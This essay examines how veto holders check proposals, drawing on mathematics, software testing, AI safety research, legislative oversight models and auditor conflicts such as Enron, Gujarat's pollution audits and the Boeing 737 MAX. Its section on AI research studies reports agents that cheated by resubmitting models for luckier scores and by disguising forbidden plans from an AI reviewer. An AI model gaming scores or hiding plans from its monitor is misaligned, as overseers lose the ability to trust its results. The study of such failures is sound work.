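Showing that a proposal has a flaw is often much easier than showing that it has none. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its current form, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another point. It says that such a map can always be reversed if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge disproved it with a counterexample that fitted into one social media post, in which he thanked the AI model Fable, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, his map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

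(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(1 + 3*u*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*u*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

Routine calculus confirms that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Anyone with a calculator can check that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that other mathematicians could easily verify such a short example. If the conjecture had been true, no single example could have proved it.

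A veto holder usually wants to know that a proposal has no serious flaws, which is a claim about every case. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) makes this point about programs that translate one problem into another. Verifying such a program means showing that it gives the right result on every input. Trying all the inputs is rarely possible. A program that takes one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

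Random testing works fairly well against honest mistakes. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, the veto holder can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of inputs. But someone planting a fault could make the program fail only on a single secret number, and a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of hitting it.

A proposer can also defeat an imperfect check without planting anything, by making many attempts and submitting one that passes. A drug company could do this by repeating its trials. If a check passes 5% of wrong answers and the problem is hard enough that only one attempt in 1,000 is right, about 50 wrong answers pass for every right one, so an AI system that keeps trying until something passes will usually give her a wrong answer. This can't happen with factoring, because two wrong numbers never multiply to 8,051, however many pairs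 he tries.

### Software that passes its tests

Most software is harder to check than a proof because nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Developers write tests instead, which cover only what they thought of. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. Some changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, and others were too poorly written to keep. The maintainers knew things about their projects that the tests didn't cover. The agents that wrote the changes dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the reviews, so the share could well be lower for current agents.

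A developer can add a test for each fault she finds. With enough effort, she can also state some properties exactly and prove mathematically that the code has them. But writing the specification for an ordinary app may take as much work as writing the app.

### Two studies of AI safety research

Two studies from August 2026 show how much the available check matters when AI systems do research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving or flattering users. An agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model with it, and saw how the model scored on several tests. It repeated this process for up to two days.

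For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated it. If every score had a random error of about two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about five points too high.

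Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a further test that the agents never saw. On this test, the leading method improved on the untrained model for all ten problems. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved its code. None of the 39 became a reported method, though the team warns that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

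The agents didn't need to be good judges of research, because the tests showed which methods worked. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton studied the choice between proposals before there are any results. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with high confidence. They asked AI models which proposal in each pair that researcher had preferred.

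The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human experts. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, especially as Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. The other 18 all scored within the range that guessing could produce. Some models switched their choice when the two proposals swapped places. Many also favoured whichever proposal better answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

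The human figure of 77% covers only pairs where one expert saw a clear difference. When the researchers first scored proposals written for the same question, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. Transcripts of their discussions suggest that the most common reason for disagreement was that they expected different things to happen, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. They also disagreed about how to weigh a proposal's importance against its chance of success, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

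More time would probably reduce the misreadings, but it wouldn't settle which proposals were better. Anthropic acknowledges that human judgement has to substitute for the truth on such tasks, so a model with better judgement than the experts would be marked down where it disagreed with them. An AI trained to match the experts would learn their mistakes along with their skill. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can be dangerous on tasks like these, where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

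### Policies that take decades

A legislature deciding on a pension reform is in a worse position than the safety researchers, who could run the experiment they chose and see the result within months. The reform's effects take decades to appear, and by then wages, birth rates and other laws will have changed too. If the legislature rejects the reform, it never sees what the effects would have been.

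Parts of such a proposal are still easy to check. A clerk can confirm the arithmetic, and an economist can test the forecasting model on past data. The legislature can also approve the reform in stages, with each stage depending on the results of the previous one. But a proposer who knows which early results will count can design the first stage to do well on them, and the drawbacks may appear only after the legislature has approved the final stage.

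## How legislatures oversee expert agencies

A legislature voting on a pension reform usually gets its forecasts from the ministry that drafted the reform. Much of what legislatures approve comes from agencies or committees that know more than the average member and have aims of their own. But unlike a patient or a roof owner, a legislature writes its own rules, so it can decide in advance whether to allow amendments, when to pay for an audit and whom to hear before it votes.

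### A bureau that wants the largest possible budget

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumes that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, power and reputation tend to grow with it. In his model, the bureau offers a fixed amount of service for a fixed total sum, and the legislature can only accept or reject the offer.

In Niskanen's example, the first unit of the service is worth about 200 to the public, and each further unit is worth 1 less. Producing *Q* units costs at least 75*Q* + *Q*²/4. A competitive industry would supply 100 units for 10,000. The public values those units at 15,000, so it would be 5,000 better off. The bureau instead expands until the total value of the service only just covers its cost:

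200*Q* − *Q*²/2 = 75*Q* + *Q*²/4, which gives *Q* = 167.

The legislature pays about 19,400 for a service worth about the same, so it would be no worse off without the bureau. The proposer in Romer and Rosenthal's model likewise asks for as much as it can without giving the veto holder a reason to refuse.

An inspector looking for waste would find none, because the bureau produces its 167 units as cheaply as anyone could, but 67 of them cost more than they are worth. Ordinary waste appears only when demand is much stronger. If the first unit were worth 400, the bureau would produce 400 units and receive 80,000, although it could produce them for 70,000. It would then have no reason to find out its lowest possible costs, let alone reveal them.

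In his 1971 book on bureaucracy, Niskanen concluded that most bureaus are too large and exploit the legislatures that fund them. Most tests have given the theory only limited support, partly because many agency heads don't seek the largest budget they can get. The theory also depends heavily on the bureau making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example, a legislature that knew every cost but could only accept or refuse the offer would still gain nothing.

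### Paying for an audit

In a 1989 model by the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, the legislature can also respond to a budget request by paying for an audit of the agency's costs. In an invented example, a service is worth 100 to the legislature and costs the agency either 40 or 80, with equal probability, and only the agency knows which. An audit costs 10 and reveals the true cost, and the legislature then pays the agency only that amount. An agency caught padding its request also suffers a penalty of 40.

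If the legislature never audited, every agency would ask for 80, but if it audited every request for 80, no agency would pad and the audits would waste money. In equilibrium, an agency with low costs pads its request one time in three, and the legislature audits half of the requests for 80. A quarter of the requests for 80 are padded, so an audit saves 10 on average, which is what it costs. The legislature gains 33 on average, compared with 20 if it couldn't audit and 40 if it already knew the agency's costs.

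Making audits cheaper reduces padding but doesn't make audits more frequent. If an audit cost 4, agencies with low costs would pad their requests only one time in nine, but the legislature would still have to audit half of the high requests to keep padding from being profitable.

The audit is useful here only because the legislature can cut the budget afterwards. If the legislature could only accept or refuse a request, it would approve one it knew was inflated, since paying 80 for a service worth 100 is better than having no service.

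### Why a chamber might give up amendments

Under a *closed rule*, a chamber must accept or reject a committee's bill as it stands, whereas under an *open rule* it can amend the bill freely. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) try to explain why the US House of Representatives restricted amendments more and more from about 1870, even though a majority of its members could have blocked the restrictions. The House was busier, with about 37,000 bills introduced from 1871 to 1881 and 81,000 from 1891 to 1901. But Gilligan and Krehbiel think the restrictions also gave committees a reason to become experts, because a committee that expects the chamber to rewrite its bill gains little from studying the subject.

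Their model works like the roof example. The committee wants 0.1 more than the chamber does, and the status quo is 0.5, which is the chamber's best guess. Their formulas give the following results.

| | Chamber's average loss | Committee's gain from studying |
|---|---|---|
| The committee doesn't study | 0.083 | – |
| It studies, under an open rule | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| It studies, under a closed rule | 0.015 | 0.088 |

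If studying lowers the committee's utility by 0.07, the committee will study only under a closed rule, which bars the chamber from amending the committee's proposal. Adopting that rule cuts the chamber's loss from 0.083 to 0.015. If studying lowers the committee's utility by only 0.04, the committee will study under either rule, but the closed rule still halves the chamber's loss because the committee has less reason to be vague. In return, the chamber accepts policies that are on average 0.1 higher than it would like.

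This bargain gets worse for the chamber as the committee becomes more biased. With a bias of up to about 0.16, the chamber does at least as well under the closed rule, however much effort studying takes. Between 0.16 and 0.20, the closed rule is better only if the committee wouldn't study without it. Above 0.20, the chamber should keep its right to amend.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, challenge both parts of this argument. They find that if all the committee's members are biased in the same direction, the closed rule's advantages outweigh its disadvantages however large the bias is. Their answer differs because they use a more informative equilibrium. With the numbers above, the equilibrium that Lubensky and Schmidbauer identify as the most informative would reduce the chamber's loss under the closed rule from 0.015 to 0.011.

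### Experts who disagree

Krishna and Morgan find, however, that if the committee's members have opposing biases, the chamber can learn everything the members know under an open rule, while some information is always lost under a closed rule.

A chamber could discourage two experts with opposite biases from misreporting. Suppose the chamber wants policy to match the true figure, while one expert wants it 0.1 higher and the other wants it 0.1 lower. If they report the same figure, the chamber adopts it. If the first reports 0.6 and the second reports 0.5, the chamber adopts 0.7. If the truth is 0.5, the first expert exaggerated but gained nothing, because he wanted 0.6, and 0.7 is as far from that as 0.5 is. If the truth is 0.6, the second expert understated it and ended up worse off, because he wanted 0.5 and an honest report would have led to 0.6. A chamber that could choose only between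 a fixed bill and the status quo couldn't respond this way.

But the chamber has to respond to reports of 0.5 and 0.6 by acting as if the truth were 0.7, a figure neither expert gave. A real legislature would probably choose a value between the two reports instead, which would give both experts reason to exaggerate.

In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) tested these theories in a laboratory, where two participants advised a third who played the legislature. The legislature did better under the open rule than under the closed one, but it didn't learn everything the advisers knew. It did worse when the advisers' biases were larger, contrary to Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium for the open rule.

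Under the open rule, the legislature also did not do significantly better with two opposed advisers than with one. Participants tended to follow a single adviser, which kept them from making very bad mistakes. When two advisers contradicted each other, participants often ignored both. Hearing both sides may therefore help little unless the legislature can also find out who is right.

Evidence from Congress is harder to interpret. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) analyzed House votes and found that bills from sponsors with more extreme preferences were less likely to come to the floor under a closed rule. This fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's view that a chamber should give up its right to amend only for people whose aims are close to its own. But party leaders also use closed rules to block amendments that would divide their members, and they would probably rather protect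 a mainstream bill than an extreme one, which could produce the same pattern.

Committees get much of their information from lobbyists, which complicates the choice. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2012) argues that if a lobbyist is moderately biased, the legislature should use a closed rule and a committee whose preferences lie between its own and the lobbyist's. If the lobbyist is strongly biased, the legislature should keep its right to amend and choose a committee biased against him.

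### Waiting for complaints

Most agency decisions never come to a vote, so legislators also have to find out what agencies do with the powers they already have. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrast two ways of doing this. In what they call police-patrol oversight, Congress takes the initiative and examines a sample of an agency's work through hearings, audits and visits. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor an agency and to complain to it, the courts or Congress itself.

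"Congressional Oversight Overlooked: Police Patrols versus Fire Alarms" argues that members of Congress sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to conducting routine inspections ("police patrols"). The people who complain do most of the monitoring, and they direct members to problems that voters care about. Inspectors might spend weeks on decisions that nobody minds and miss one that badly harms a town. So a legislature that holds few inspections may still be overseeing its agencies.

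People complain only if they know about a harm and have a good enough reason to act. Suppose one rule costs a single company $5 million and another costs ten million people $2 each. The second rule does four times as much harm, but nobody will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to recover $2. People also can't complain about harm they don't know of, such as a benefit payment that a hidden error has made too small. If no organised group speaks for these people, the legislature receives no complaints, just as it would if the agency were doing a perfect job. It can find such cases only by looking for them itself, for instance by checking a random sample of decisions.

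Alarms can also make officials behave worse. According to a chapter in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), politicians who are being watched may try to avoid bad news even when this harms voters. The chapter's case study is criminal justice, where a murder by a prisoner released early makes the news, but a prisoner being held for years longer than necessary usually doesn't. The chapter concludes that such alarms sometimes help voters, but much less than full information would.

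Bellodi notes in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* that researchers know little about who raises these alarms or which of them get Congress to act.

### When to believe an informant

A legislator who receives a complaint has to decide whether to believe it, since the person complaining may be as biased as the agency. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) models a legislator who must choose between a proposal and the existing policy. She knows what the existing policy does but not what the proposal would do. An informant who knows both says which is better for her. In the model, four conditions can help her learn from him: shared interests, penalties for lying, a chance that his claim will be checked, and effort he must make to inform her.

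A legislator who knows that an informant wants what she wants can follow his advice. Penalties and checks matter when she can't be sure of that. In Lupia and McCubbins's example, an informant gets $19 if proposal X passes, $24 if proposal Y passes and $11 if the legislator rejects the proposal. Suppose both proposals would be bad for her. He gains $8 by persuading her that X is good and $13 by persuading her that Y is good. A $10 penalty would deter him from lying about X but not about Y.

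This assumes that someone always catches him. If someone catches him only half the time, the expected penalty is $5, and he lies about both. The penalty would then have to be more than $26 to keep him honest about Y. In Congress the penalty is often a loss of access, because members may no longer want to see a lobbyist caught giving false information. This probably deters lobbyists who need to come back next year more than those with a single bill at stake.

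A legislator can infer how much someone cares about a proposal from the effort or money they put into it. An agent who pays $100 to make a proposal must expect to gain at least $100 from it, so the legislator can rule out a trivial change. But she doesn't learn whether the change is good for her, and she learns very little when proposing takes almost no effort. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Language models make it even easier to send thousands of letters that all read differently.

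A check is credible only if someone other than the agency knows the facts and has reason to reveal them. Lupia and McCubbins therefore think that legislators learn most where power is divided among rivals. In the United States, the president, two chambers and competing committees can all contradict one another. The internal policy committees of Japan's long-ruling Liberal Democrats partly served this purpose, while ordinary members of the British Parliament had the fewest rival sources of information.

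British members were also the least free to act on what they learned, because they needed their party's endorsement to stand for election, whereas American candidates can win a primary without the leadership's support. The comparison is plausible, but it is based on the number of potential informants, not on what legislators in each country knew. The laboratory result about conflicting advisers is also a reason to doubt that more rivals always means more learning.

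### Five insurance measures in California

Voters often have even less time than legislators to study a proposal. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance measures. The texts were long and technical, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million. The insurance industry backed some of the measures and opposed others.

For *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked how they had voted on insurance reform ballot measures, tested what they knew about the contents, and asked whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently.

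The industry's position could guide voters even if the industry wasn't trustworthy. A driver who wants lower premiums, and knows that insurers want to keep them high, can treat the industry's opposition to a measure as a reason to support it. The industry opposed Proposition 103, which ordered insurers to cut their rates, and it was the only measure to pass, with 51% of the vote.

Lupia couldn't assign knowledge at random, so voters who knew the insurance industry's position may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't capture. The study also judged voters' decisions by how closely they matched those of well-informed voters, who can themselves be wrong about what a law will do. Knowing an interest group's position is least useful when voters don't recognize the group or when it hides its identity behind a pleasant name. The insurers' position would also have misled voters on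 any measure that hurt both voters and insurers.

### Legislatures with few experts of their own

Many American state legislators work part-time with little staff, and lobby groups offer them model bills that are ready to introduce. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the wording of state bills with that of model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings companies together with mostly conservative state legislators. He found that legislators relied on the model bills more where they had less time, staff and experience.

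A conservative legislator may be right to trust a group that shares her general views. But the companies that help write its model bills can have a narrow interest in one clause, and a legislator without staff is unlikely to find it. More staff might not change how she votes, though, since she may have wanted such a law anyway.

In 1995 the US Congress stopped funding one of its own sources of expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. Congress had created the office in 1972, and it produced about 750 studies for committees on subjects such as energy, medicine and defence. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, which gave both parties some reason to trust it. When it closed, members lost a source of advice that had no stake in their decisions, though it is hard to say which laws would have been better if it had survived.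 Congress's audit office has since built up a science and technology team that does some of the same work.

In Britain, ministers make much of the detailed law through statutory instruments, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. The Hansard Society, a research charity, counted 17 rejections among about 170,000 instruments in the 65 years to 2015. By then, the House of Commons hadn't rejected one since 1979.

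Parliament may reject so few instruments because members approve most of them by doing nothing. Most instruments that Parliament can reject become or remain law unless one of the two houses objects within about 40 days, and the government largely controls whether the Commons gets time to debate them. The few refusals could also mean, as with company boards, that ministers avoid proposing anything Parliament would reject, but ministers have little reason to fear a vote that will probably never take place. The count of rejections also misses the corrections that parliamentary committees persuade departments to make to some instruments.

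### Rules drafted and reviewed by AI

Agencies have begun to use AI to review and write the rules that legislatures are supposed to oversee. In July 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on an AI tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. The team aimed to eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations by using the tool to find those the law no longer required. According to an internal presentation, the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in less than two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had made several mistakes, including labeling correctly written rules as misreadings of the law.

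In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials told staff that a first draft might take 20 minutes. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Officials would still review the drafts.

Faster drafting can help, because agencies often take years to replace rules that everyone agrees are out of date. But in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the chamber gives up some control to the people who write its bills because they have studied the subject. If an official forwards a draft he hasn't studied, the legislature gives up the same control and may get no expertise from him in return. A long, careful-looking draft also no longer shows that anyone put much work into it.

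Legislators have been getting similar tools. In September 2025, the US House of Representatives announced that it would give Microsoft's Copilot to as many as 6,000 staff. Copilot could help a small office compare a new rule with the law behind it, which staff might otherwise not have time to do. The housing department's tool reportedly made mistakes on the same task, so the office would still need someone who knew the law well enough to notice such mistakes.

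## Checkers with conflicts of interest

A veto holder who can't check a proposal herself can rely on somebody who can. Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, and aviation regulators rely on engineers to test a new aircraft. But the checker has his own interests and knows better than she does how carefully he looked, so she now has to judge him as well as the proposer.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 companies publish sound accounts and 10 publish misleading ones. A careful auditor approves all the sound accounts and catches eight of the misleading ones, so the chance that accounts he approves are misleading is 2 in 92, or about 2%. A compliant auditor approves everything, so the chance stays at 10% after his approval. If half of all auditors are of each kind and an investor can't tell them apart, the chance that approved accounts are misleading is 6 in 96, or about 6%. An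 objection still shows her that the accounts are misleading, because only careful auditors object and they approve all sound accounts.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

American law requires public companies to hire and pay outside auditors. Enron, one of the country's largest energy companies, hired Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms. Enron hid losses and debts in partnerships that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from. In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and how much he was earning. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that Andersen could manage the risks, and kept the client.

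Andersen also earned $5.7 million from work connected with the partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). An inquiry for Enron's board found evidence that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, including its duty to tell the board about weak controls. Andersen replied that the inquiry was an attempt to shift blame away from Enron's leaders. The board had an interest in blaming its auditor, so the inquiry had a conflict of interest too.

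Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings, and Andersen's collapse put another 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditing firms and punish them for poor work. The act moved the job of hiring the auditor from managers to a committee of outside directors. It also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. That was a large change, because by 1999 services other than auditing brought the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

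Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did more to make auditors look independent than to make them independent. Auditors can still sell tax services to their clients, and the oversight board the act created can grant exemptions from its bans on selling other services. The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to a colleague every five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely, and the company being audited still pays the firm.

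### Believing what suits the client

Moore and colleagues think auditors rarely sell their approval of accounts they know to be false. In their view, most auditors who go wrong sincerely come to believe what suits the client, a process they call moral seduction. Someone with a stake in a conclusion tends to notice the evidence for it and pick holes in the evidence against it. People are also readier to accept a slanted proposal from somebody else than to make one themselves. This makes auditors more likely to accept slanted figures, because they only have to approve or object to what the client has prepared. The same presumably applies to many veto holders.

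Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor might gradually become complicit. In the first year, he lets through an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are covering up the violation together. At each step, he would lose income and goodwill immediately if he objected, while the penalty for staying silent is uncertain and years away.

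Unconscious bias calls for different remedies than bribery. Heavier penalties may deter an auditor who takes bribes, because he knows what he is doing, and investigators may find an incriminating email. An auditor who believes his own opinion sees no reason to fear a penalty for lying, and he leaves no such email. When American regulators held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the accounting industry's lobbyists pointed out that nobody had shown that this work had tainted a single audit. If the bias is unconscious, we would expect that lack of proof even if the consulting had tainted many audits.

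Experiments provide some direct evidence for unconscious bias. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements were as slanted as their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said publicly. The evidence from real audits is weaker. Studies disagree about whether large consulting fees bias auditors, and Nelson, an accounting researcher, argued for collecting more data before reforming anything. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that waiting was riskier than reform.

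### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have rarely changed how auditors are hired and measured the effects. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did both with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator.

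Under the rules, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 factories in and around the state's two largest cities, and Duflo and colleagues picked about half of them at random for a new scheme with four parts:

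- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use him.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

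Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories that still chose their own auditors, without having warned those auditors that they might. The repeat readings showed how often each group of auditors had wrongly reported that a factory was within the legal limits. The percentages below follow from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

| Share of readings within the limit | Factory chose the auditor | New scheme |
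|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new scheme removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Under the old one, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor can write down a barely passing reading without measuring anything, and it probably attracts less attention than a very good one.

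A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that factories in the new scheme also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, and the legal limit is 30. Part of this result comes from a few extremely dirty factories outside the scheme. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

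The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly those far above the limits. These were also the factories the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or ordered utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over 10 times the limit. Honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

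### Which part of the scheme worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the common pool and the repeat inspections together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without inspections, auditors could take the higher fee and still make up their readings. If factories kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, whatever the inspectors found. And if the regulator assigned auditors but underpaid them, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

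Paying auditors by accuracy started a year later, and the evidence for it is separate but weaker. The pollution that auditors in the scheme reported had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. Nothing similar happened at the other factories. The bonuses are the most likely cause, but Duflo and colleagues didn't assign them at random, so something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors outside the scheme became more accurate shortly after an engineer rechecked one of their factories.

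The trial does rule out the possibility that the scheme simply attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories in the scheme.

It is harder to say what this means for moral seduction, because Gujarat's problem looks closer to corruption than to unconscious bias. Auditors who charge too little to cover the measurements and then report a number just under the limit are probably not deceiving themselves. A second engineer can also repeat a pollution measurement, whereas an auditor judging whether a company has valued its assets fairly has more room to persuade himself, and a recheck may only produce another opinion. But Gujarat does count against relying on rotation, one of the reforms Moore and colleagues favour, because the state already forced factories to change auditors and most violations still went unreported.

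Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the scheme's benefits at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300. They followed the factories for only about two years and warn that the inspectors might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The regulator in Gujarat could find independent engineers to repeat a measurement. With a new airliner, the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

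Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a sensor failed. The Democratic majority on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had several times failed to alert it to possible safety problems. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing in 2016, including that it might activate repeatedly, but didn't tell the FAA.

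Boeing also withheld the results of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it, according to earlier committee findings reported by Good Morning America. Boeing therefore influenced which parts of the design the FAA examined, as well as who examined them.

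A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Ignorance therefore doesn't explain everything that went wrong at the FAA, and more experts wouldn't have helped if its managers had overruled them too.

The FAA could hardly replace all the manufacturers' checkers with its own staff, because it would need engineers who knew each design almost as well as its designers. A law passed in December 2020 takes the smaller step of requiring the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose for this work, but the manufacturers still pay them.

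### A checker that voters pay for

Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and executives' pay. A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies can't study every vote, so it may pay a proxy adviser to study them and recommend how to vote. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), covers almost 40,000 meetings and has more than 1,600 institutional clients. The voters pay ISS to judge the managers, so it doesn't need the managers' approval the way Andersen did. But ISS isn't fully independent of them, because it also sells consulting to companies.

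A proxy adviser's influence is hard to measure because shareholders may oppose a bad pay plan for the same reasons the adviser does. Malenko and Shen (2018), in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a paper they had published two years earlier, describe a way around this. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked closely at a company's pay plan only if the company's one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below its industry's median. Companies just below that cutoff are much like those just above it, but ISS opposed about 25% of pay plans just below it and 10% just above. If shareholder support is also lower just below the cutoff, ISS's recommendations are the likely reason.

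Malenko and Shen estimate that a negative recommendation lowers support for a pay plan by 25 percentage points. Because recommendations changed for only 15% of companies at the line, this effect implies that average support was about four points lower just below it. In 2012, after ISS had dropped the rule, there was no such gap. Strictly, the estimate applies only to votes on pay at companies near the line in those two years. These votes are advisory, though opposition above 20% tends to make companies change their plans.

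ISS's influence was strongest where shareholders were small or traded often, and so had little reason to do their own research. Individual investors seem to take much less notice of it. *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) cites a study by Brav, Cain and Zytnick in which ISS opposition was associated with a 51-point difference in support among institutions and a 2-point difference among individuals. Some of the 51-point difference is presumably due to institutions reaching the same view as ISS on their own.

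### When many voters follow one adviser

Following an adviser can make each voter better informed but the vote as a whole less accurate. Suppose 101 shareholders with equal votes each have a 60% chance of judging a proposal correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow an adviser who is right 80% of the time, each shareholder will be right more often, but the majority will be right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

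This comparison overstates how much research shareholders would do without the adviser. If none of them would have done research, the majority would have been right half the time, and 80% would be a big improvement. In *Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Malenko model advisers who sell recommendations to voters, and conclude that these advisers make votes better informed only if the advisers' own information is good enough.

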